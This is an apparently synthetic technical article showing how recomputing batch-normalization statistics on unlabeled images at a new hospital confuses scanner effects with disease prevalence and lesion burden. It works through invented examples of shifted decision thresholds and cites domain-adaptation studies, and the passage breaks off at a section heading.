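# Disease prevalence and lesion burden as confounders when batch-normalization statistics are recomputed at a new hospital

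## Batch normalization and its recalibration at a new hospital

A neural network that analyzes medical images tends to be less accurate at hospitals that did not supply its training data, because their scanners may come from another manufacturer, their radiographers may follow another protocol, or their pathology laboratories may stain slides a little darker. Retraining on local images would help, but a specialist would have to spend time labeling them.

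A much less demanding remedy uses a component that many image networks already contain. Batch-normalization layers rescale a network's internal signals with stored means and variances, and whoever runs the network can replace these with new ones computed from unlabeled images from the new hospital. Recalibration here means this replacement, not the adjustment of predicted probabilities that the word often refers to. The training data are the source, the new hospital's data are the target, and the target images used to compute the new statistics are the recalibration batch. Recalibration can undo much of the effect of a new scanner, but the means and variances also depend on how many of the patients are ill and how much of each image is diseased.

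### Channels, activations and the formula

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Each number, called an activation, corresponds to one position and is large where the local pattern resembles the filter's. An early channel may respond to edges in one direction. In a network for chest X-rays, a deeper channel may respond to something like a dense, rounded opacity. Nobody assigns these roles, and many channels have no simple description.

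Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a way to keep these numbers in a steady range while the network trains. Every training step changes the early layers, so the later layers face inputs whose distribution keeps moving. Their remedy standardizes each channel separately. An activation $x$ becomes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction expresses the activation as a number of standard deviations above or below the channel's average. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ then move the result to whatever range suits the next layer, and training sets both of them together with the filter weights. With $\gamma$ equal to the standard deviation and $\beta$ equal to the mean, the layer would return the original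 activation, so normalization costs the network nothing in what it can represent. It paid off in speed: one of Ioffe and Szegedy's image classifiers matched its unnormalized counterpart in a fourteenth of the training steps.

In a convolutional network, batch normalization computes each channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all images in the batch and all positions. For $m$ images and a channel of $p \times q$ positions, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ summarize $m \cdot p \cdot q$ activations. A batch of 32 images with a 56 × 56 channel gives 100,352 of them. Every position has equal weight, so a patch of black air beside the patient counts as much as a patch of liver of the same size.

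### Where the means and variances come from

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the small batch of images the network is processing at that step, so the output for one image depends a little on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy found this variation useful in training but unwanted afterwards, when the same image should always produce the same output.

In ordinary use, the network normalizes with stored statistics. These are usually running averages, as described in *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors. After each training batch, the stored mean $\mu$ becomes $(1-m)\mu + m\mu_B$, where $\mu_B$ is the batch's mean and the momentum $m$ is 0.1 by default. The variance is updated the same way. With that default, the last 22 batches carry about nine tenths of the weight. The statistics are fixed once training ends, so the whole layer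 amounts to one multiplication and one addition per activation. A hospital that installs the network therefore receives averages computed from the source hospitals' data.

Recalibration replaces only those averages. The filter weights, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay the same, while the target images run through the network and each layer's new mean and variance are computed from the resulting activations. *Input-Layer Starvation* takes a plain average over 200 batches of 4,096 unlabeled records. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, instead recomputed the statistics for every batch at prediction time. That suits a service that handles a continuous stream of images, but a patient's result can again depend on which other patients are in the batch. A hospital avoids this if it pools its target images once and then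 freezes the new values.

At the end of the paper that introduced batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy asked whether recomputing only the means and variances might let a network generalize to new data. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a method called Adaptive Batch Normalization (AdaBN). The paper hypothesized that the weights store information about the labels, while the normalization statistics store information specific to the data's source.

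In a pilot experiment, each batch held 64 photographs from one of two collections that covered the same object categories, and all the means and variances of one layer were joined into a single list of numbers per batch. From that list, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, for shallow and deep layers alike. The statistics therefore carry a strong trace of origin, but the pilot did not test whether they carry anything else, because the two collections shared the same categories. The first accuracy gains from recomputing the statistics were modest. On Office-31, a benchmark of office objects photographed in three settings, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%.

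### Why recomputation suits a change of scanner

Suppose that at the target hospital every activation in a channel equals $ax+b$, where $x$ is what the source scanner would have given for the same patient. The gain $a$ is positive, and both $a$ and the offset $b$ are the same for all images and positions. With the same patients, the channel's mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and its standard deviation $a\sigma$. Leaving out the tiny $\varepsilon$,

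$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and gain and offset have vanished. Some made-up numbers show what happens without recalibration. Let a channel have mean 100 and standard deviation 20 at the source, so that an activation of 140 lies two standard deviations above average. A new scanner with a gain of 1.2 and an offset of 30 turns the 140 into 198. The stored statistics place it at 4.9. They also place a perfectly average activation, now 150, at 2.5, higher than the unusual one used to be. The recomputed statistics, a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 24, put the 198 back at exactly 2 and the 150 back at 0.

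For greyscale images, the argument applies to every channel of the first layer. A convolution is a weighted sum, so if the scanner multiplies all pixel values by $a$ and adds $b$, each channel is multiplied by $a$ and shifted by $b$ times the sum of its filter's weights. A normalization layer placed directly after that convolution cancels both changes, so the deeper layers receive the same input as they would have at the source hospital, apart from small effects at the image border. For colour slides, the cancellation is only approximate, because a darker stain can change red, green and blue by different factors and the filters mix the three, so no single gain describes the result.

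Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, describe this uniform gain and offset as the best case for the method, and stress that the same $a$ and $b$ must hold across images and positions. Medical scanners meet that condition to varying degrees. An acquisition shift is a change in the images caused by how they were made, not by differences between patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* attributes it to different scanners or imaging protocols, and distinguishes it from cases where the disease itself looks different in the anatomy or where doctors apply the labels differently. Differences in staining and image processing are also acquisition shifts. For example, the same knee may look grainier when scanned by a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine with a weaker magnet.

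Madaan, Sodickson and colleagues (2023), in *On Sensitivity and Robustness of Normalization Schemes to Input Distribution Shifts*, tested several such changes on knee MRI. They trained networks on clean images to recognize ligament, meniscus and cartilage damage, then simulated scanner faults in the test images. Recomputing the statistics helped the networks rank diseased images above healthy ones when the fault was the type of noise that varies with field strength, or a herringbone pattern from an electrical discharge in the receiver. It helped less with the other faults, including a bias field, where brightness drifts smoothly across the image. The algebra would lead us to expect the bias field result, since a bias field multiplies different positions by different factors. Normalization schemes that compute statistics from each image separately did better in these tests, but adopting one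 requires retraining the network.

### How much it has helped

The method became popular because of its results on artificially corrupted photographs. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are copies of two standard photograph collections with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions added at five severities. Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the statistics separately for each corruption at each severity, then averaged the accuracies.

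| Test images | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (clean) | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet (clean) | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 63.2% | 60.9% |

Gains of nine to eleven points are large for a method that needs no labels and no training. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reported typical improvements of 10 to 15 points in ImageNet-C's summary error score, and recommended the adjustment whenever one expects images from outside the training distribution. Nado and colleagues were more cautious because they found weaker results on naturally occurring shifts.

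The clean rows of the table deserve as much attention as the corrupted ones. Nothing was wrong with those images, and recomputation still cost two points on CIFAR-10. Burns and Steinhardt traced the loss to the random crops used in training, which leave a black margin on many of the images. The stored statistics described images with margins, the test images had none, and recomputation shifted every activation to make up for a difference that had been harmless. When they applied the same random crops to the images that supplied the new statistics, clean accuracy returned to 94.8%. (On ImageNet-C the same precaution lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%, so it is no cure-all.)

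These networks are older, but the technique is still in use. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) describes AdaBN as a state-of-the-art approach to removing differences between experimental runs in cell microscopy. In surgery, Jiang, Peng and colleagues isolated the contribution of the statistics in *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations* (2026). Their network marks the pixels that belong to instruments in endoscopic video. They added synthetic blood, blur, darkness or smoke, each at three strengths, to 901 video frames and scored the output with the Dice coefficient $2|P\cap G|/(|P|+|G|)$, where $P$ is the predicted region and $G$ is the true one. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

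The average Dice score over the twelve conditions was 0.853 with stored statistics and 0.886 with recomputed statistics. Also optimizing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ added only about 0.001, while optimizing them with the stored statistics lowered the score to 0.847. Nearly all of the recovery therefore came from recomputing the means and variances. Processing time rose slightly, from 9.8 to 11.1 milliseconds per frame.

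The average gain came entirely from the darkest condition, where recomputation raised the score from 0.369 to 0.871, turning a useless network into a good one. In nine of the other eleven conditions, it lowered the score slightly, by 0.007 to 0.030. Across those eleven conditions, the mean score was about 0.897 with the stored statistics and 0.888 with the recomputed ones (calculated from the published averages). A repeat on video sequences not used to choose the network gave similar results, with a large gain in the dark and small losses in ten of twelve conditions. Two features of the design limit how far these results apply to a hospital. Jiang and colleagues processed one frame at a time, so each frame supplied its own statistics. They also used the same 901 frames in every condition, so the content of the images never changed along with their quality.

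Recalibration is still attractive to a hospital because it needs no labels and no access to the source hospitals' images, which privacy rules often make unavailable. It takes one pass through the data on modest hardware, and it can be undone as long as someone keeps a copy of the original statistics.

### The patients in the recalibration batch

When a model moves to a new hospital, the patients change along with the scanner. Prevalence is the share of images or patients in a set that have the disease. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 cases in the test set from Duke University were malignant (46%), as were 27 of 103 from Emory University (26%) and 447 of 449 in a third set, from iCAD. These are research collections, so they are a poor guide to prevalence among either university's patients, but someone might well compute new statistics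 from sets like these.

Lesion burden is the share of an image's pixels, or a scan's voxels, that diseased tissue occupies. On a 512 × 512-pixel computed tomography (CT) slice, a round tumour 50 pixels across covers about 0.7% of the image, and one 200 pixels across covers about 12%. Prevalence, severity and lesion burden together make up the case mix.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a network performs at a fixed cut-off on its score. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. In a set of 1,000 screening mammograms, ten of them from women with cancer, a network that flags nine of those ten has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, its specificity is 90% too, and eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. With a higher cut-off, the network would flag fewer healthy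 women for recall but might miss another cancer.

Three hypothetical hospitals will serve as test cases from here on. The first is a breast-screening programme that recalibrates on its first 200 mammograms, none of which shows a cancer. If five women in a thousand have cancer, this happens in about 37% of batches of that size. The second is a cancer centre that recalibrates a liver network on its own CT scans. Because other hospitals refer their advanced cases there, nearly every patient has a tumour, and many of the tumours are large. The third is an emergency department that recalibrates on a batch of 64 chest X-rays, of which 63 are unremarkable and one shows a small, rare tumour. If that tumour covers 1% of its image, it accounts for about one in 6,400 of the pixels in the batch.

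## Why batch statistics cannot separate scanner effects from disease

The liver network's activations at the cancer centre differ from those at the source hospital, and recalibration removes the whole difference in each channel's mean and variance. It should remove only the part caused by the scanner, which is the difference between these patients' activations on the new scanner and what their activations would have been on the old one. Nobody scanned these patients on the old scanner, so the second set of activations is not available. The only available comparison is between the two hospitals, which differ in their patients as well as their scanners.

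*When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines site differences in brain imaging as a causal effect, the difference between a person's measurements on two scanners when only one of them is observed. Unless each person is scanned on both, estimating this effect requires two conditions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being scanned at either site, and among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the site must be as good as random. Medical referral undermines both conditions, since patients come to the cancer centre because their tumours are advanced, while the screening programme's 200 mammograms include no cancers.

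### Disease, anatomy, scanner and image

*Causality matters in medical imaging* describes how both patient and scanner affect the image. Disease changes the anatomy, and the scanner turns the anatomy into an image. The paper's test for the direction of causation between image and label is whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Retouching a picture of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so in this case the disease causes the image.

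Hospitals differ in how many patients have the disease, how the disease changes their anatomy, and how the scanner renders that anatomy. Any of these differences can raise a channel's mean, so the mean alone is not enough to tell whether the scanner or the patients caused the rise.

In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the images within each class look the same. A diseased image therefore produces the same activations as before, and the stored statistics still suit it. In acquisition shift, recomputing the statistics is the right response if the change is a uniform gain and offset. Manifestation shift is the paper's term for a change in how the disease appears in the body, such as when one hospital's patients arrive with later-stage tumours. According to the paper, correcting for it requires strong assumptions about the form of the change.

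Other authors divide these shifts differently. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses the term "target shift" for what is called label shift here, and also considers class proportions and class appearance changing together. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) list scanner differences under both covariate shift, where the images change but the diagnosis for a given image does not, and conditional shift, where the appearance of each class changes. The categories overlap because their definitions mention only images and diagnoses. When the graph includes anatomy separately, a new scanner and a different kind of tumour are separate arrows, even if their effects on the pixels look alike.

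The problem also affects segmentation, where the network outlines a tumour. A specialist draws the outline on the image, so the image causes the label rather than the reverse. From this, *Causality matters in medical imaging* concludes that if only the patients' anatomy differs between hospitals, a rule learned at one remains valid at the other. But the recomputed means depend on the tissue in the images, so large tumours change them, and recalibration then alters a rule that was still valid.

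Recalibration treats every change in the mean and variance as acquisition shift. The premise, as Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) state it in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, is that changes in the activations come mostly from unwanted shifts, so the method should eliminate them. Attributing every change to acquisition is exactly right only if the recalibration batch has the same case mix as the training data, at least as far as case mix affects the mean and variance, and the procedure does not check whether it does.

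Their two collections of liver ultrasound images show how much can change at once. The source images came from a transplant centre, where several operators used seven devices over nine years. The target images came from 55 patients with obesity at another institution, all scanned on a single machine that the source centre had not used. Fatty liver was present in 84% of the source images and 69% of the target images. Counted by patient, source prevalence was only 71% (142 of 199), because patients with fatty liver contributed more images each, but the image-level figure is the relevant one because batch normalization averages over images. Obesity affects how ultrasound waves travel through the body, so some of the difference in image quality comes from the patients and not the machine.

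Even two hospitals with identical patients can fail the condition. A developer may train the network on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, or cut training patches only from areas that contain lesions. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that both practices effectively change the prevalence. The stored statistics then describe the training batches, which may not resemble the patients at any hospital.

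### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

Comparing ill patients with ill patients and healthy with healthy would remove much of this confounding. Researchers who pool measurements from several scanners often use ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts the average and spread of each measurement site by site, much as recalibration adjusts each channel. ComBat accepts the diagnosis as a covariate, a known characteristic whose effect the adjustment should preserve. *Comment on Ibrahim et al. The Effects of In-Plane Spatial Resolution* recommends adding a covariate when one centre has a larger proportion of advanced tumours than the others. *Evaluation of radiomic feature harmonization techniques for benign and malignant pulmonary nodules* gives the example of malignant lung nodules, which are more likely than benign ones to come from contrast-enhanced scans. An adjustment for contrast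 that ignored the diagnosis could therefore remove some of the difference between malignant and benign nodules. *TRAECR* (2025), which describes a tool for preparing positron emission tomography scans, also warns that if users omit an unevenly distributed biological factor, ComBat may attribute part of its effect to the scanner.

Adjusting for a covariate such as age helps less when the sites' patients barely overlap in it. Bridgeford and colleagues simulated 300 measurements from two sites, one with mostly younger people and the other with mostly older people. A standard correction that included age overshot, so the site that had higher values before the correction had lower values after it. The method had extended a straight line into age ranges where one site had little data. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, calls the task "fundamentally ill-posed" when site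 and biology vary together.

Recalibration uses no covariates, since the target images have no labels. It is close to running ComBat with the diagnosis left out.

### The mean and variance of a mixed batch

A short calculation gives the size of the error. Take one channel and, for simplicity, one activation per image. On the old scanner, healthy images have mean $m_0$ and variance $s_0^2$, and diseased images have mean $m_1$ and variance $s_1^2$. Let $D=m_1-m_0$ be the difference between the two means and $p$ the share of images that are diseased. The mean of the whole batch is

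$$\mu(p)=(1-p)\,m_0+p\,m_1=m_0+pD.$$

Part of the variance comes from differences among images of the same group, which contribute the weighted average $(1-p)s_0^2+p\,s_1^2$. The rest comes from the distance between the groups. If $D$ is positive, the healthy group's mean lies $pD$ below the overall mean and the diseased group's mean lies $(1-p)D$ above it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives

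$$(1-p)(pD)^2+p\,\big((1-p)D\big)^2=p(1-p)D^2,$$

so the variance of the batch is

$$\sigma^2(p)=(1-p)s_0^2+p\,s_1^2+p(1-p)D^2.$$

The mean changes linearly with prevalence. The last term of the variance is zero when everyone is healthy or everyone is ill, and largest when the two groups are equal in size. In a channel that responds strongly to lesions, $D$ is large and both statistics depend heavily on $p$. Prevalence does not affect a channel that has the same mean and variance in both groups. When each image supplies many positions, $p$ becomes the share of positions that diseased tissue affects, so it depends on lesion burden as well as prevalence.

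Burns and Steinhardt illustrate the effect of prevalence with an example in which half of the training images are diseased. Activations for healthy images follow $N(-2,1)$, a bell curve with mean −2 and variance 1, and those for diseased images follow $N(2,1)$. The network classifies an image as diseased if its activation is above 0. Here $D=4$, so the mean is $4p-2$ and the variance is $1+16p(1-p)$, which gives 0 and 5 in training. If one image in eight is diseased, the mean becomes −1.5 and the variance 2.75, even with the same scanner. A fall in prevalence from 84% to 69%, as in the liver collections, would lower the mean of such a channel by 0.6.

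Now add a scanner that turns every activation $x$ into $ax+b$, at a hospital with prevalence $p_T$. The recomputed statistics cancel the gain and offset exactly, as they did when the patients were the same, and leave $(x-\mu(p_T))/\sigma(p_T)$. But the network learned from activations that training had normalized at a different prevalence, $p_S$. If $z=(x-\mu(p_S))/\sigma(p_S)$ is the value it learned to expect, recalibration instead supplies

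$$\frac{\sigma(p_S)}{\sigma(p_T)}\,z-\frac{(p_T-p_S)\,D}{\sigma(p_T)}.$$

Recalibration has therefore replaced the scanner's gain and offset with a new gain and offset that depend only on case mix and disappear when the two prevalences match. Since $a$ and $b$ do not appear in the expression, the error does not depend on the size of the scanner's effect. If a hospital has the same scanner as the source hospital and recalibrates as a precaution, it introduces the full error without correcting anything.

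Equal prevalence is not always enough, because the mix of subgroups within a class also affects the mean and variance. In another example from Burns and Steinhardt, all the images are negative. Half cluster around −9 and half around −1, each cluster has a variance of 1, and the threshold is again 0. If the share of the −9 cluster rises to three quarters, the mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Restoring the old mean and variance moves the −1 cluster to about 1.9, on the wrong side of the threshold, although no image has changed class. Severity could have a similar effect if two hospitals have the same disease prevalence but one sees more advanced disease.

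### Two hospitals with the same statistics

Suppose two new hospitals use the network from the two-group example (the figures here are invented). Hospital A has the same scanner as in training, but 75% of its images show disease. Hospital B has the training prevalence of 50%, but its scanner is new, with a gain of 0.894 and an offset of 1.

At A, the mean is $-2+0.75\times4=1$ and the variance is $1+0.75\times0.25\times16=4$. At B, the patients alone would give a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. The scanner changes the mean to $0.894\times0+1=1$ and the variance to $0.894^2\times5\approx4$.

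Recalibration therefore subtracts 1 and divides by 2 at both hospitals. This is exactly right at B, where an activation that would have been $x$ on the old scanner arrives as $0.894x+1$ and becomes $x/2.236$, the same value the stored statistics would have produced from $x$. At A the activations needed no correction, but recalibration in effect moves the threshold from 0 to 1. Any procedure that receives only the mean and variance has to treat A and B alike, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

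After recalibration, A's channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, just as in training, but the class means have shifted. Healthy images now average −1.5 instead of −0.89, and diseased images average 0.5 instead of 0.89. Burns and Steinhardt note more generally that aligning the overall distributions of two datasets may leave the distributions within each class misaligned.

Hospitals A and B are only two of the possible explanations. For any prevalence, a gain of $2/\sigma(p)$ and a suitable offset produce a mean of 1 and a variance of 4:

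| Share of images diseased | Scanner's gain | Scanner's offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 5 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 1 |
| 75% | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 2 | −3 |

The new scanner maps an activation of 0, the old threshold, to the offset, so the last column also shows where that threshold belongs on the new scanner. In these five cases, it could be anywhere from −3 to 5. Recalibration always puts it at 1, which is correct only if the new hospital has the same disease prevalence as the training data.

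A histogram of all the activations would distinguish A from B. A has a small hump at −2 and one three times as large at 2, while B has two equal humps at about −0.8 and 2.8. Batch-normalization statistics do not retain these shapes, and a small or faint lesion may not produce a separate hump. Even the full histogram cannot distinguish the table's first and last rows. Both give exactly $N(1,4)$, so a batch of healthy patients on one scanner looks the same as a batch of ill patients on another.

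*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for recovering both the class proportions and a change in appearance shared by all classes from unlabeled target data. One condition is that the class distributions be linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Every class must also be present in the target data, so the screening programme's 200 cancer-free mammograms do not qualify.

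*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a related result about estimating a network's accuracy on unlabeled data. Even with labeled source data and the full distribution of the target images, no method can consistently give the right answer under both covariate shift and label shift, so estimating accuracy requires an assumption about what changed.

### Whether a larger batch helps

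Statistics recomputed from a few dozen images are noisy, and using more images reduces the noise but not the bias. At hospital A, the correct mean to subtract is 0, but the mean of a batch of 64 images would typically fall within about 0.25 of 1, and the mean of 6,400 images within 0.025 of 1.

Using more images is worthwhile because it removes chance variation in which patients are in the batch. At a hospital with a true prevalence of 50%, the share of diseased images in random batches of 64 varies by about six percentage points either way, which moves the mean by 0.25 in the two-group example. But a larger batch will still reflect the hospital's own case mix, which may be far from that of the training data.

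Collecting more mammograms would barely help the breast-screening programme. Suppose its network has a channel like the one in the two-group example, with cancer in half of the training images and a training mean of 0. The channel averages −2 over the programme's 200 cancer-free mammograms. If the programme waits until it has 20,000 mammograms, about 100 of them with cancer, the average rises only to −1.98.

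### Whether many channels identify the cause

Batch statistics cannot separate a scanner effect from a change in prevalence, even in a network with thousands of channels that all process images of the same patients. Suppose the labeled source images give each channel's healthy and diseased means and variances. At the target, each channel adds two measurements, its new mean and variance, and two unknowns, its gain and offset. Prevalence is one more unknown, shared by all channels, so $k$ channels give $2k$ measurements and $2k+1$ unknowns. For any assumed prevalence, some set of gains and offsets fits the measurements exactly, no matter how many channels there are.

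Channel means can separate scanner effects from disease only if we can limit what the scanner can do. Suppose a scanner adds the same offset to two channels and does nothing else, while disease raises the first channel by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. If both means rise by 1, the scanner is responsible, but if only the first rises by 1, prevalence has increased by 25 percentage points. If disease instead raises both channels by 4, a rise of 1 in both could have either cause. We can therefore identify the cause from the channel means only if we know the class differences and the scanner's effect does not lie along them. To learn which directions the scanner's effect can take, we need more information, such as scans of the same people on both machines.

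A theorem in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows that partial overlap between the two directions also causes trouble. The paper's method reweights the source classes until the overall distribution of the features matches the target's. Some mismatch may remain within each class, but the method measures only the sum of these mismatches. If the healthy and diseased mismatches point in opposite directions and cancel, the overall distributions match even though neither class does. The theorem bounds the true error by a multiple of the overall mismatch. When the angle $\theta$ between the two class mismatches exceeds 90°, that multiple is $2/\sin^2\theta$. It is 4 at 135° and about 66 at 170°, so when the class mismatches nearly cancel, a small overall mismatch does not rule out a much larger true error.

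Real shifts often leave distinguishable patterns. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a framework for distinguishing prevalence shifts, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two. With 1,000 test images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts on average. When acquisition and prevalence had both changed, the rate was 100% on a collection of retinal images, 77% on chest X-rays and 79% on mammograms. These rates are encouraging for a warning system, but recalibration is harder because it requires knowing how much of the change in each channel came from the scanner.

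## How a change in prevalence shifts the decision threshold

When prevalence differs between source and target, recalibration leaves each channel with an unwanted gain and offset. In a network that classifies whole images as healthy or diseased, for example, the gain and offset have the same effect as a new cut-off, even though no one at the hospital has changed the threshold.

### The effective threshold

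Take a channel that settles the diagnosis by itself, with one activation per image. On the source scanner's scale, the network flags every image whose activation $x$ exceeds some threshold $t$. Write $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ for the channel's mean and standard deviation in the source data, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ for the values that the target's patients would have produced on the same scanner. With stored statistics, an activation exactly at the threshold normalizes to $(t-\mu_S)/\sigma_S$. Recalibration changes nothing after the normalization step, so this remains the value an image has to exceed. The network now flags an image if

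$$\frac{x-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}>\frac{t-\mu_S}{\sigma_S},$$

which is the same as $x>t'$ with

$$t'=\mu_T+\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_S}\,(t-\mu_S).$$

This $t'$ is the effective threshold, the cut-off on the original activation scale that is equivalent to applying the unchanged cut-off after recalibration. As before, the new scanner's gain and offset cancel. Burns and Steinhardt describe the same operation as keeping the threshold fixed and shifting and rescaling the target activations to match the source's mean and standard deviation.

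The threshold stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean, regardless of the patient mix at the target hospital. A threshold one standard deviation above the source mean moves to one standard deviation above the target mean. If the threshold was exactly at the source mean, $t'$ is the target mean.

### The two-group example at three prevalences

In the two-group example, the threshold of 0 equals the training mean, so recalibrating at prevalence $p$ moves the effective threshold to $4p-2$. Before recalibration, the threshold lies two standard deviations from the centre of each group, and sensitivity and specificity are both 97.7%.

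In Burns and Steinhardt's case of one diseased image in eight, matching the batch mean of −1.5 to the training mean pushes the healthy group from $N(-2,1)$ to $N(-0.5,1)$, much closer to the threshold. On the original scale, the healthy group stays put and the threshold drops to −1.5, half a standard deviation above the average healthy image. Specificity falls to 69%. (This percentage and those that follow are arithmetic on the example, not measurements.)

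For any two bell-shaped groups with the same standard deviation $s$, a balanced training set and a threshold midway between them, the formula reduces to

$$\text{specificity}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{pD}{s}\right),\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-p)D}{s}\right),$$

where $D$ is again the distance between the group means and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. As one class becomes rare, the threshold approaches the centre of the other.

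At 1% prevalence, the effective threshold is −1.96 and specificity is about 52%. Among 1,000 people screened, 990 are healthy, and the network flags about 479 of them, compared with 23 when it uses the stored statistics. It finds almost no additional cancers, because it would detect nearly all ten with the stored statistics. At 90% prevalence, as at the cancer centre, the threshold rises to 1.6 and sensitivity falls to about 66%. Among 1,000 patients, 900 are ill, and the network misses about 310 of them instead of 20, while avoiding two false alarms.

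The breast-screening programme with no cancers in its 200 mammograms does even worse. With $p=0$, its specificity is $\Phi(0)$, or 50%, for every value of $D$, so even a network that separated healthy and cancerous images more widely would flag half of the healthy women.

At 1% prevalence, the batch average is −1.96, compared with 0 in training, because nearly everyone is healthy. Recalibration corrects this difference as if the scores were too low, raising every score by 1.96. In training, the network flagged the half of the images that scored above average. After recalibration, roughly half of the images score above average at any hospital, so the network flags about 489 of the 1,000 people screened and about 590 of 1,000 patients at the cancer centre, both close to the training set's prevalence of one half.

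The order of the scores does not change in this one-channel example. All of the loss in performance comes from where the threshold falls, so a hospital can recover some of it by choosing a new threshold using labeled local images.

### The direction that Bayes' rule asks for

If a disease is rare, a given image is less likely to show it, so a network should demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. Bayes' rule says how much stronger. In the two-group example, an activation of $x$ is $e^{4x}$ times as likely in a diseased image as in a healthy one, and the odds of disease are therefore

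$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{4x}.$$

If a missed case and a false alarm cost the same, the best policy is to flag an image when these odds exceed 1. That happens above

$$t^*=\tfrac14\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The best threshold is 1.15 at 1% prevalence and −0.55 at 90%. Recalibration moves the threshold in the wrong direction in both cases, to −1.96 at 1% prevalence and 1.6 at 90%.

| Share diseased | Best threshold | Threshold after recalibration | Errors per 1,000, best threshold | Errors per 1,000, stored statistics | Errors per 1,000, recalibrated |
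|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15 | −1.96 | 3 | 23 | 479 |
| 12.5% | 0.49 | −1.5 | 14 | 23 | 270 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 90% | −0.55 | 1.6 | 12 | 23 | 310 |

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that this result holds beyond the numbers chosen here. Their setting has two bell curves of equal spread, balanced training data and a threshold halfway between the curves. If only the class proportions change, moving the threshold to the new mean always produces more errors than leaving it alone. The proof uses the fact that the error curve has a single minimum, at the Bayes threshold. When disease becomes more common, that minimum lies below the old threshold and the new mean lies above the old threshold, so the error rises steadily from the minimum to the new mean. Jhawar and Wang shift only the mean, but in this setting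 recomputing the variance as well would not move the threshold any further.

Weighting both errors equally is a poor fit for screening, where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall, so a screening programme might well use a threshold below 1.15. But −1.96 would be too low. The odds of disease at that activation are about one to 250,000, so the threshold makes sense only if one missed cancer is as bad as 250,000 false alarms. The cancer centre's threshold of 1.6 would make sense only if one false alarm were as bad as about 5,400 missed tumours.

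*Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Its method adapts a shared network to each user by learning how far to move each part of the network, including the stored means and variances, towards the values in that user's unlabeled batch. When the users' photographs differed in image quality, the learned rates for the means and variances were positive. When only the class proportions differed, the rates were negative, so the best results came from moving the statistics away from those of the batch.

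In the paper's example, two groups are centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the share of positive cases rises from one half to five sixths. After this rise, the formulas above give an accuracy of 89% with stored statistics and 71% with full recalibration. A negative recalibration rate can lower the threshold to its best value, about −0.5, which raises accuracy to 93%.

The damage was just as clear on real photographs. Each test user had 80 CIFAR-10 images from each of two classes and five from each of the other eight. Recomputing the statistics lowered average accuracy from 73.0% to 54.5%, whereas adjusting the network's output for estimated class proportions raised it to 80.7%. With corrupted images and even class proportions, the same recomputation raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.5%, so the small batches of 20 images do not explain the loss. When the images were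 corrupted and the proportions uneven, recomputation lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 50.4%.

### Why the commonest class suffers most

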